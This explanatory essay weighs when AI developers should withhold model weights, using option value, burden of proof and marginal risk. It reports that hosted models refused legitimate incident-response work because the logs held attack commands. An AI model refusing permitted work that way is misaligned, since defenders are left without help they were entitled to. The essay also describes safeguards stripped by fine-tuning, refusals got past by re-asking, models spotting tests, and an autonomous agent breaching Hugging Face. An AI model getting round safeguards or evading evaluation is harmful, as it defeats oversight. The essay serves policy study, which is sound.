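# When to withhold AI model weights: decision criteria and capability thresholds

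## What is decided when a developer withholds model weights?

The weights of an AI model are the billions or trillions of numbers it learned in training, and they determine its output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and change the model without its developer. So the developer of a new model has to decide who gets the weights. Withholding them means not publishing them, whether or not the developer offers the model to customers in some other way.

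The usual alternative to releasing weights is hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's servers and users send it requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). Anthropic offers its Claude models this way. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild such a model from scratch without the training data and code. This hardly matters when judging danger, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model. Licence terms hardly matter either. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

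People mostly alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of new examples to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to legal drafting, medical note-taking or a minority language. With different examples, it can also teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some providers also sell fine-tuning of models they host, and customers have used it to override safeguards, but the provider can at least inspect the examples and close the customer's account.

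### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers train some safeguards against misuse into the model's weights, for example by teaching it to decline harmful requests. They run others outside the model, on their own servers. Filters screen inputs and outputs, staff and software watch for patterns of abuse, and developers ban offending users.

Publishing a model's weights removes server-side protections. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, which a developer loses once the weights are public. A host can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Sites that distribute models can take one down, which stops casual users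 but does little about anyone who already has a copy.

Safeguards trained into a model are released with its weights, but most then offer little protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, reviews the evidence. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and the model can generate those examples itself. "Unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Sometimes an attacker needs no fine-tuning. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

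Filtering the training data is more robust than adding defences after training. If a developer removes hazardous material before training, the model never learns the hazardous capability, so a downloader has nothing to restore. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Users can still supply the missing information while the model runs, through documents or a search tool, and researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capability.

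This is why a developer cannot simply reuse its safety assessment of the hosted version. An attacker who downloads the weights gets the model without the rest of the hosted product. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer should judge the model by what a well-resourced team could get it to do through fine-tuning.

### The choices between publishing now and never

A developer that hesitates to publish has several other courses open, and it can combine them.

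A developer that withholds a model's weights can offer hosted access only. This keeps the server-side safeguards in place and lets the developer publish the weights later, whereas it cannot withdraw weights once they are published.

A developer can give vetted security teams the model first, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before everyone else gets the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares this defender-first window to the software security custom of telling a vendor about a flaw and allowing time for a patch before publishing it. The risk during the window is that attackers find another route to a comparable capability, much as someone else might discover a software flaw before it is patched. A related option is controlled download, in which only approved users receive the file. This gives them nearly everything that open weights would, but a single leak would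 make the weights public.

Publication after a delay is the oldest of these options. The standard example is GPT-2, which OpenAI published in successively larger versions during 2019. A recent case combined a delay with early access for defenders. When Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights to strengthen the safeguards, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By the company's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, against 24.4 for its predecessor. Security partners tested it in controlled settings, broader access followed, and Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, later than it had announced. Two weeks is enough time to test a model, but it gives defenders very little time to fix the flaws that the tests find. A Concordia AI researcher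 quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so this assessment is not fully independent.

Finally, a developer can publish the weights of a model other than its best one. OpenAI kept GPT-5 on its servers and in August 2025 published the weights of two separate models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A developer can also alter a model before release, as Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general coding skills. Its stated aim, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), was to avoid open weights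 that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It offered the model through its own apps and API first, with the weights to follow by 4 November.

On its own test of exploiting real software flaws, Moonshot reported that the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%, and the release version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts removed about a sixth of the gain. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot chose to keep, and that probably limits how much this method can reduce cyber capabilities.

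### Threshold, uplift and marginal risk

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government changes what it allows. One example is the ability to break into a company network from start to finish without human help.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person has. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 15 of 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is five percentage points.

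Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It can be small even when the capability is large. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, more than double the score of the model it replaced, but Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already open, scored 85.7% on the same test. On that one measure, Moonshot's release added little to what an attacker could already download.

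A model's marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. Tse and colleagues would compare a model being considered for release with proprietary models as well as with other tools. But a hosted model with working safeguards is less useful to an attacker than downloadable weights with the same capabilities, so a developer that treats the two as equivalent will underestimate the risk of its own release. Bengio and colleagues warn that even if each release in a series is acceptable compared with the one before, the series can raise the total risk substantially.

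### What the decision weighs

Every criterion for withholding model weights has to weigh the benefits lost against the danger of release. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and security teams can do the same with defensive tools. Users can adapt the model to languages and trades that the developer did not think worth serving. Researchers can study its inner workings, which some kinds of safety research require, and check the developer's claims about it. Small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train, which reduces the dominance of a few large companies. No single company can change the model its users rely on or take it away from them.

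Figures on these benefits are scarce. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they inferred it from research on open-source software and open science. The commercial motive for releasing weights is easier to see. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days and it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that open weights let other companies run the model on their own hardware, which could bring it to far more users than Moonshot could serve. A developer that withholds its weights gives up this wider distribution.

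On the other side of the scale are four dangers for which developers have proposed limits:

- Cyberattack. A model may find flaws in software and carry out an intrusion in many steps. Defenders need much the same skills, which makes this the hardest of the four to cut out cleanly.
- Biological and chemical weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.
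- Loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it.
- Large-scale manipulation of what people believe and do, which some developers include.

DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 covers all four, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). There is some disagreement about whether loss of control belongs in a rule specifically about weights. Tse and colleagues keep a red line for it but leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release worsens this risk.

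The size of the largest models limits both the benefits and the dangers of releasing their weights. Cornelißen puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, and Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters. Neither a student nor a criminal working alone can easily run such a model. This protection is partial, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the result for anyone who can rent the hardware.

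### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when to publish an advanced model's weights; one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. That was easier to live with while the strongest open models had modest abilities in the areas that matter here. Then in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began tracking in 2023, at a time when open models trailed the closed frontier by months rather than years. The developers that might publish the next such model began to act: Z.ai with its delay in August, Moonshot with its cuts in October, DeepSeek with written conditions in December. Each drew its own line in its own way. A complete rule would have to settle five things:

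- the level: how much dangerous ability is too much in each area, and whether the limit for a downloadable model should be lower than for a hosted one;
- the measure: which tests show that a model has reached that level, and whether testers examine the model as released or after fine-tuning it for harm;
- the default: whether the developer publishes or waits when the tests are inconclusive;
- the decider: the developer itself, an outside body or a government;
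- enforcement: what happens when a developer publishes anyway, and what the others may do when a rival does.

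## Does irreversibility justify waiting, and who should have to prove their case?

A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall published ones, so the ability to wait has value. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s. They have shown that this value can be calculated and that it is sometimes too small to justify the delay, even when the developer is in doubt.

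### Where the idea of option value comes from

A simple cost-benefit study of a plan to clear a forest compares the expected benefit of clearing it with the expected benefit of preserving it for good. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that this comparison leaves out a third option, which is to preserve the forest for now, learn more about what it is worth, and then decide. Clearing the forest removes that option, so a study that ignores the possibility of learning makes clearing look better than it is.

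Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, names three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. People tend to forget the last condition, but delay gains nothing if no one will know more next year.

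Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to company investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes their simplest case. A firm can spend a fixed sum on a factory whose product will either rise or fall in price next year. Building now may be profitable on average, but if the firm waits a year, it can see the new price and choose not to build if the price has fallen. Dixit and Pindyck count the loss of that choice as part of the cost of building now.

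None of these economists thought that irreversibility alone justifies waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) answers a critic by quoting Arrow and Fisher's original paper, which says that an irreversible action may still be the right one, and that irreversibility only reduces the action's benefits before they are weighed against its costs as usual.

### A worked example with weights

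Suppose a developer has finished a model and can publish the weights now or one period later, where a period might be six months. Publishing yields a total benefit to everyone of 10 in each period that the weights are public. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also causes a harm of 150. After one period, the developer will know whether the model is dangerous.

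| | Model is safe (90%) | Model is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average, so a developer that considered only "now or never" would publish. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the developer publishes a safe model one period late and never publishes a dangerous one. The option to wait therefore adds 4. Waiting gives up 10 if the model is safe (9 on average) and avoids a net loss of 130 if it is dangerous (13 on average), which yields the same gain of 4.

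Economists use "option value" for two different numbers here, which can confuse anyone comparing studies. The 4 is option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense: how much better off the developer is when it can wait than when it must choose between publishing now and never. Arrow and Fisher's version, called quasi-option value, is 9. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines it as the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Waiting is worth 9 if the developer learns in the meantime and 0 if it doesn't, because publishing uninformed for the one remaining period would bring 10 and risk an average harm of 15. Both numbers lead to the same decision. A reviewer who has already compared release with an informed wait should not add a bonus for irreversibility, because the comparison already includes it.

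The example makes the strong assumptions that waiting sacrifices only the lost benefit, settles the question completely, and does no lasting damage. It also assumes that nobody else publishes a comparable model in the meantime, that the developer offers no hosted access while it waits, and that a benefit next period counts as much as a benefit now. The result also depends on how long the model stays useful. If the benefits ran for six periods instead of two, with the harm still at 150, releasing now and waiting one period would tie, because even a dangerous model would go on being useful for longer.

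Getting the basic figures right may matter more than the adjustment for waiting. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as counting the benefits to other countries. For model weights, the equivalent problem is estimating the true values of the 10% and the 150, which are both invented here.

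### How the option to wait shifts the burden of proof

In the example, the burden of proof is how low the chance of danger, *p*, must be before the developer should publish. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, release is worthwhile when 20 − 150*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below 13.3%. If the developer would learn whether the model is dangerous, 20 − 150*p* must also exceed the value of waiting, 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be below 7.1%.

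Between 7.1% and 13.3%, the developer should wait even though publishing would do more good than harm on average. Anyone who wants the weights released immediately must therefore prove that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, and also that another period of testing is worth less than what would be lost by waiting.

The standard tightens as the possible harm grows. If the harm is 1,500 instead of 150, *p* must be below 0.67%. A developer probably could not establish so small a probability with a few weeks of tests. For catastrophic dangers, requiring proof of safety is therefore close to a ban, and most of the disagreement is about whether the harm could be that large.

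The same arithmetic shows how much evidence is worth. A test that revealed whether a model was safe before the first period began would let the developer publish safe models at once and withhold the others, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, or 13 more than publishing without the test. A test that takes a whole period adds only 4, so quick tests are worth much more than slow ones. Fisher and Hanemann point out that nobody should pay more for information than its expected value, so some tests are not worth their price.

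These sums count all of the harm, but much of it would fall on people other than the developer. A developer that captured the whole benefit would wait only if it bore more than 73% of the harm. If it bore less than 13%, it would publish even a model it knew to be dangerous.

Developers can also be biased toward withholding. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that hosted access protects a company's subscription revenue and keeps its users dependent on it, so the company may prefer to withhold weights for reasons unrelated to danger. In either case, a developer's preference is poor evidence of what is best for everyone, so someone else should check the argument, whichever side has the burden of proof.

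### What can make waiting the worse choice

Waiting prevents harm only if attackers can't get an equally dangerous substitute in the meantime. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, such a substitute becomes available during the wait with probability *s*. The harm of 150 then happens anyway, and the developer might as well publish and collect the remaining benefit of 10. Overall, waiting is worth 9 − 14*s*, which falls below 5 once *s* exceeds about 29%. This calculation treats all attackers alike, although some can obtain substitutes much more easily than others.

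Bad tests, like substitutes, make waiting less valuable. If the developer's tests miss a dangerous model with probability *m*, waiting is worth 9 − 14*m*, because the developer will publish any dangerous model the tests miss. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In this example, a developer that waits for a test that misses a third of dangerous models does worse than one that publishes immediately.

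#### Where the knowledge comes from

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases in which people can learn without taking the irreversible step from cases in which they can learn only by taking it. An oil company learns whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells, while a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. If only release could show whether a model was dangerous, waiting would be worth nothing in the example, so releasing now, at 5, would be better. If waiting settles the question with probability *q* and otherwise teaches nothing, it is worth 9*q*, so *q* has to be above 56% for waiting to be better than releasing now.

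Fisher and Hanemann thought that research without development was often the more relevant case, because the main doubt usually concerns the damage rather than the profits. The same is probably true of weights. A developer can retrain its own model for harmful tasks, let outside testers try to misuse it, and watch how customers use a hosted version. But it has to publish the weights to learn what thousands of strangers will build with the model, how many people will bother to misuse it, and whether small organisations will use it to defend themselves. These facts concern the benefits as much as the dangers. They are also hard to learn safely, because a developer cannot try publication on a small scale first, the way an oil company can drill one well before it develops the whole field. The closest it can come is to publish a smaller model or give a few users access.

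#### Losses that delay makes permanent

The argument for waiting also weakens if delay itself does lasting damage. The OECD chapter illustrates this with climate policy. People have argued for postponing emissions controls until the science improves, because society cannot recover money spent on unnecessary controls. But warming continues during the delay, and some of its damage is permanent too. When both courses have irreversible costs, option value does not automatically favour waiting.

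Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes two harms of withholding AI model weights. Without strong open models, the skill of training and running AI may become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to adapt or govern it. Defenders also build their protections by working with capable models, so some protections won't get built if defenders lack access. The company publishes open-weight models and has an interest in this argument, but it accepts that every expansion of access increases the number of people who can misuse a model.

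*Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that a hosting company may suffer a serious breach or come under political control, and that many users may lose a service at once. Its model compares release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanently controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of cases where assumed lasting losses from controlled access were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% of cases where they were in the highest quarter. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages don't estimate how often controlled access is right, but they show that the choice of policy is sensitive to losses that arguments for withholding often leave out.

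In the worked example, a lasting loss above 4 makes immediate release better. But most losses from withholding are easier to reverse than a release. A developer can end the delay by publishing, even if skills and markets take years to recover.

#### Hosted access and time to prepare

Two other changes to the example favour waiting. One is to let defenders use the time. When *s* is 50%, waiting is worth only 2, which is less than release. If defenders could remove the danger in half of the cases where it exists, before any substitute arrived, waiting would be worth 6, which is again more than release.

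The other is to let the developer host the model while it waits. Suppose hosted access delivers 6 of the 10 units of benefit each period and the provider's safeguards contain the danger. Waiting is then worth 15.6 instead of 9, and releasing now is better only if the chance of danger is below 2.7% or the chance of a dangerous substitute is above 73%. Real safeguards sometimes fail, and the 6 is a guess. For a hospital that cannot send its data to anyone, hosted access may be worth nothing. Still, much of the disagreement about waiting is over how much of the benefit of open weights a hosted model can provide.

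### When nobody can estimate the danger

Suppose the tests come back inconclusive before the first period begins, and nobody expects better ones. The option to wait then has no value. The standard returns to 13.3%, so a developer that still puts the chance of danger at 10% should publish. Many people would object to that conclusion, usually on the basis of the precautionary principle.

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against serious or irreversible harm without first demanding full proof of it. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rule is fairly modest because it lets governments consider what a measure costs. The 1998 Wingspread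 Statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

Unlike option value, precaution gives a reason to hold back even when waiting would provide no new information, and the Wingspread version also specifies who must produce the evidence. The OECD chapter argues that option value still applies when probabilities are unknown, if waiting may reveal them. So although nobody has probabilities for most AI dangers, precaution's ability to work without them is less of a difference than people often suggest.

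The best-known criticism of the strong version, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every course carries some risk. The worked example shows how this happens under a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Releasing a dangerous model ends at −130, while waiting ends no lower than 0, so the rule favours waiting. But if a dangerous substitute might appear, the worst outcome under waiting becomes −140, because the same harm occurs and society has also lost a period of benefit. The rule then favours release, however unlikely the substitute is.

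Some supporters of the precautionary principle respond by narrowing it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that worst-case reasoning makes sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, the threats are realistic, some of the options could end in disaster, and people care little about gains beyond a safe minimum. Help with biological weapons may well meet these conditions, because few legitimate users would miss it. Hacking skill fits them much less well, since people who protect computer systems want most of the same skills and would lose a great deal without them. So someone who accepts the principle could reasonably apply it to biological weapons and use ordinary cost-benefit reasoning for hacking.

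There is also the practical objection that governments acting too soon may entrench measures that do not work. But if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The objection to acting early is stronger against a permanent law than against one developer's decision to hold a model back for three months, which the developer can reverse at any time.

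### Four default rules

A default rule determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It also determines who has to gather evidence, because the side that would lose by default has the incentive to find it.

Under "open unless shown dangerous", those who fear the release must show the danger. They are mainly government institutes and independent researchers. If their tests are inconclusive, the developer publishes. US policy, which supports open-weight models and favours monitoring them over restricting them in advance, is close to this default. The default makes sense for small models, because the likely harm is low and a small developer may not be able to afford extensive testing. It does not suit the most capable models, because outsiders cannot test a model before publication without the developer's help. Once the weights are public they can test as much as they want, but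 a finding of danger comes too late to stop the release.

Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, since an uneventful record is some evidence that the models it covers are safe. But it is much weaker evidence about a model with abilities that none of them had.

They recommend something close to the opposite default for advanced models, "closed unless shown safe," under which a developer should open a model only with credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks. The developer pays for the evidence and withholds the weights if the results are inconclusive. This puts the burden on the party that has the model and knows it best. But it is hard to know when the developer has done enough. Tests can reveal a danger, but no set of tests covers everything an attacker might try, so a strict reviewer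 could always ask for one more. Large companies can afford repeated testing more easily than small ones, and a company that earns its money from hosting has no reason to hurry.

A withheld model therefore needs conditions for looking at the decision again. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests four events that should each trigger a review before the next generation of models:

- another country's developers publish new weights;
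- the cost of running models falls substantially;
- users are seen to be removing safeguards;
- defenders fail to put promised protections in place.

Some of these events would support release and others more caution. Adding a fixed review date would be sensible, since a developer could otherwise wait indefinitely for one of them.

A third default depends on a capability threshold. Models below the threshold are open unless someone shows them to be dangerous, and models above it stay closed unless the developer shows them to be safe. In the worked example, the threshold belongs at the level of ability where the chance of danger passes 7.1%. The developer pays for the tests that show which side its model is on and, if the model is above the threshold, for the safety case as well. This avoids burdening harmless models, but it doesn't settle what happens when the tests cannot show which side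 a model is on.

Companies that could not rule out dangerous biological help from their 2025 models added safeguards and released the models anyway. A developer of open weights cannot rely on filters in the same way, because they stay on its servers when others download the weights. It has to state in advance whether an unclear result counts as crossing the threshold. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if attackers have a substitute for one and not for the other. On this view, crossing a capability threshold is a good reason to look more closely, but it cannot settle the decision alone.

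Thinking Machines Lab proposes that at each step a developer "choose the most open option the evidence supports". A model might go first to vetted defenders, then to customers through a monitored API, then to customers who can fine-tune it on the company's servers, and only then to everyone as weights. The developer pays for the testing but can earn money from the model in the meantime. When the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays at its current stage. Some knowledge comes only from use, and each earlier stage produces some of it while the developer can still withdraw access.

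Moving in steps has some theoretical support. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns about a risky technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can expand at each date and moving the cap as evidence arrives. The firm is always free to expand more slowly than the cap allows. This resembles the staged approach, except that a regulator sets the cap, whereas Thinking Machines Lab leaves the judgement with the developer. The proof also assumes that the firm is at least as eager to expand as society would want, so it does not cover a developer that is too cautious because most of the benefit of its open weights would go to other people.

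The company applied its rule to its own open-weight model, Inkling. After internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a study of harmful fine-tuning, it concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so this was a fairly easy case.

The rule doesn't specify how much evidence counts as support, which would matter in a harder case. Monitoring customers reveals only part of what an attacker could do with the weights, so the evidence will often be weakest for the last step, from hosted access to publication. If the developer doesn't take that step whenever the evidence is inconclusive, then for the weights themselves the rule amounts to "closed unless shown safe". It sacrifices less than that default does on its own, because many users can already use the model while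 the developer looks for an answer. For models near a dangerous level of ability, that makes it the easiest of the four to defend, as long as someone other than the developer can examine the evidence. For models far below that level, the extra stages would mostly add delay.

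## Whom does withholding delay?

The value of withholding depends on whom it delays, for how long, and what those people would have done with the model. The option-value example gave every attacker the same chance of finding a substitute, but an intelligence agency may steal or build a model, while someone with a grudge and no budget will use whatever is free to download. Defenders' resources vary as much. A bank can pay for the best hosted model, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of firms depend on may not be able to.

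### The marginal-risk framework

The usual starting point is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure, which they adapted from the threat modelling that security engineers use. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
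3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition, including by using the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Someone who claims that a release is dangerous therefore has to show that a particular kind of attacker could do something new with the model, and that neither existing defences nor new ones would be likely to stop it. Showing that the model gives accurate information about a pathogen isn't enough, since a search engine may give the same information. An analyst can also compare the release with a hosted release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues want an analyst who does this to check how well the host's safeguards work, because hosted models are not automatically safe.

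They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and nobody had yet documented criminals succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let non-experts make them of a specific person, sometimes on a phone, and there were already victims. The image models posed the larger marginal risk despite being less capable, because they gave many people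 an ability they had lacked and there were few ways to stop those people from using it.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models' hacking ability jumped in 2026, so the conclusion is not reliable evidence about current models. The procedure is still useful, but evaluators have to repeat it for each generation. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

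Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot settle a release decision. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, account for what would be lost by withholding the model, or cover unforeseen dangers. Some of the 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and a framework that leaves the six steps to critics suits those companies. But a regulator could instead require the developer to complete them before publishing.

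### Small increments and moving baselines

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 1%, and a rule permits any release that adds less than 0.5 percentage points. If ten releases each add 0.2 points, all ten pass, and the yearly risk rises to 3%. If the developers had measured from the original 1% each time, the third release would have failed, because the total increase by then was 0.6 points.

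The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called this a "boiling frog" scenario. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that a developer can pass any marginal limit by taking smaller steps, and that the total increase grows with the number of developers. A footnote concedes that simply adding the increases can overstate the total, because if two systems could each cause the same disaster, the second adds little risk. That correction is fair when developers all measure their models against the same starting point, but it doesn't apply when each measures against the world that earlier releases created, because those increments sum exactly to the total rise.

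*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that companies are inconsistent about whether they use a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The choice of baseline can decide the result. In hacking tests, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was a big advance on Moonshot's previous model but not on DeepSeek's open one.

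*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks allowed some comparison with competitors' models. Meta's provision was especially permissive because a model reached the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Any adequate substitute would therefore keep a release below the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using all available models as the baseline because poorly safeguarded models are already widespread, and each makes the next one look acceptable.

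The objection is a sound criticism of the rule, but it doesn't change the calculation for a single decision. Once nine releases are public, withholding the tenth prevents 0.2 points of risk, not 2. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how much risk this release adds today and how far total risk has risen since a fixed date. A problem with capping the total rise since that date is that the last developer must give up its release for a small reduction in risk, while earlier developers gave up nothing.

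Even the claim that a release adds nothing because a substitute exists needs checking. Williams and colleagues say it holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They were writing about companies that weaken safeguards because a rival has, but the conditions apply equally to publishing weights. The first two also depend on the attacker. A state agency will know about a rival's model and can switch easily, while an amateur may not know about it or be able to switch.

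### How long each group has to wait

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models these differences mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute if a developer withholds its weights. Defenders can too, but they often have less money and fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic misusers mostly do not look for a substitute, and act only if a capable model is easy to get.

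Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so its chance of having one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*) and its average wait is 1/λ years. The rate covers every way of getting a substitute, including theft and copying a model through its outputs. In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries (λS), an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders (λD), an average wait of about 17 months.

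Publishing the weights raises everyone's chance of access to 100%. If a group can put the capability to use with effectiveness *q*, release adds *q*·e^(−λ*t*) to its expected capability at time *t*. That is the effectiveness multiplied by the chance that the group would still have had nothing. With *q* set to 1 for everyone, the baseline gives these figures after one year:

| Group | Rate (λ) | Has a substitute anyway | Added by release |
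|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | about 0 | about 0% | about 1.00 |

Releasing a model's weights helps the most capable attackers least and amateurs most. Withholding them therefore mainly keeps the model from people who would never have found another one.

Commey's model also measures access over the whole period, not only at one date. It discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. A group that has to find a substitute keeps a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted access it would have had from immediate release, which is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. Under restriction, adversaries get more discounted access than defenders exactly when their λS is greater than the defenders' λD.

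Adversaries still lose 27% of their access under restriction, but defenders lose more. The group that finds substitutes faster can still gain more from release. If adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5) but are five times as effective with the model, release adds 0.68 to their capability after a year and 0.61 to the defenders'. If defenders find substitutes faster, with rates of 1.5 against 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to their own.

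The model does not adequately support the claim that adversaries are faster. Its list of routes to a substitute omits ordinary paid use of the hosted AI model, which is how many security teams would get the capability. If the host sells access to any team that can pay, the defenders' rate, λD, could be far above 0.70 and defenders would have the advantage.

Paid access can still fail when defenders need it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. This is a single incident, and nobody has counted how often such refusals occur.

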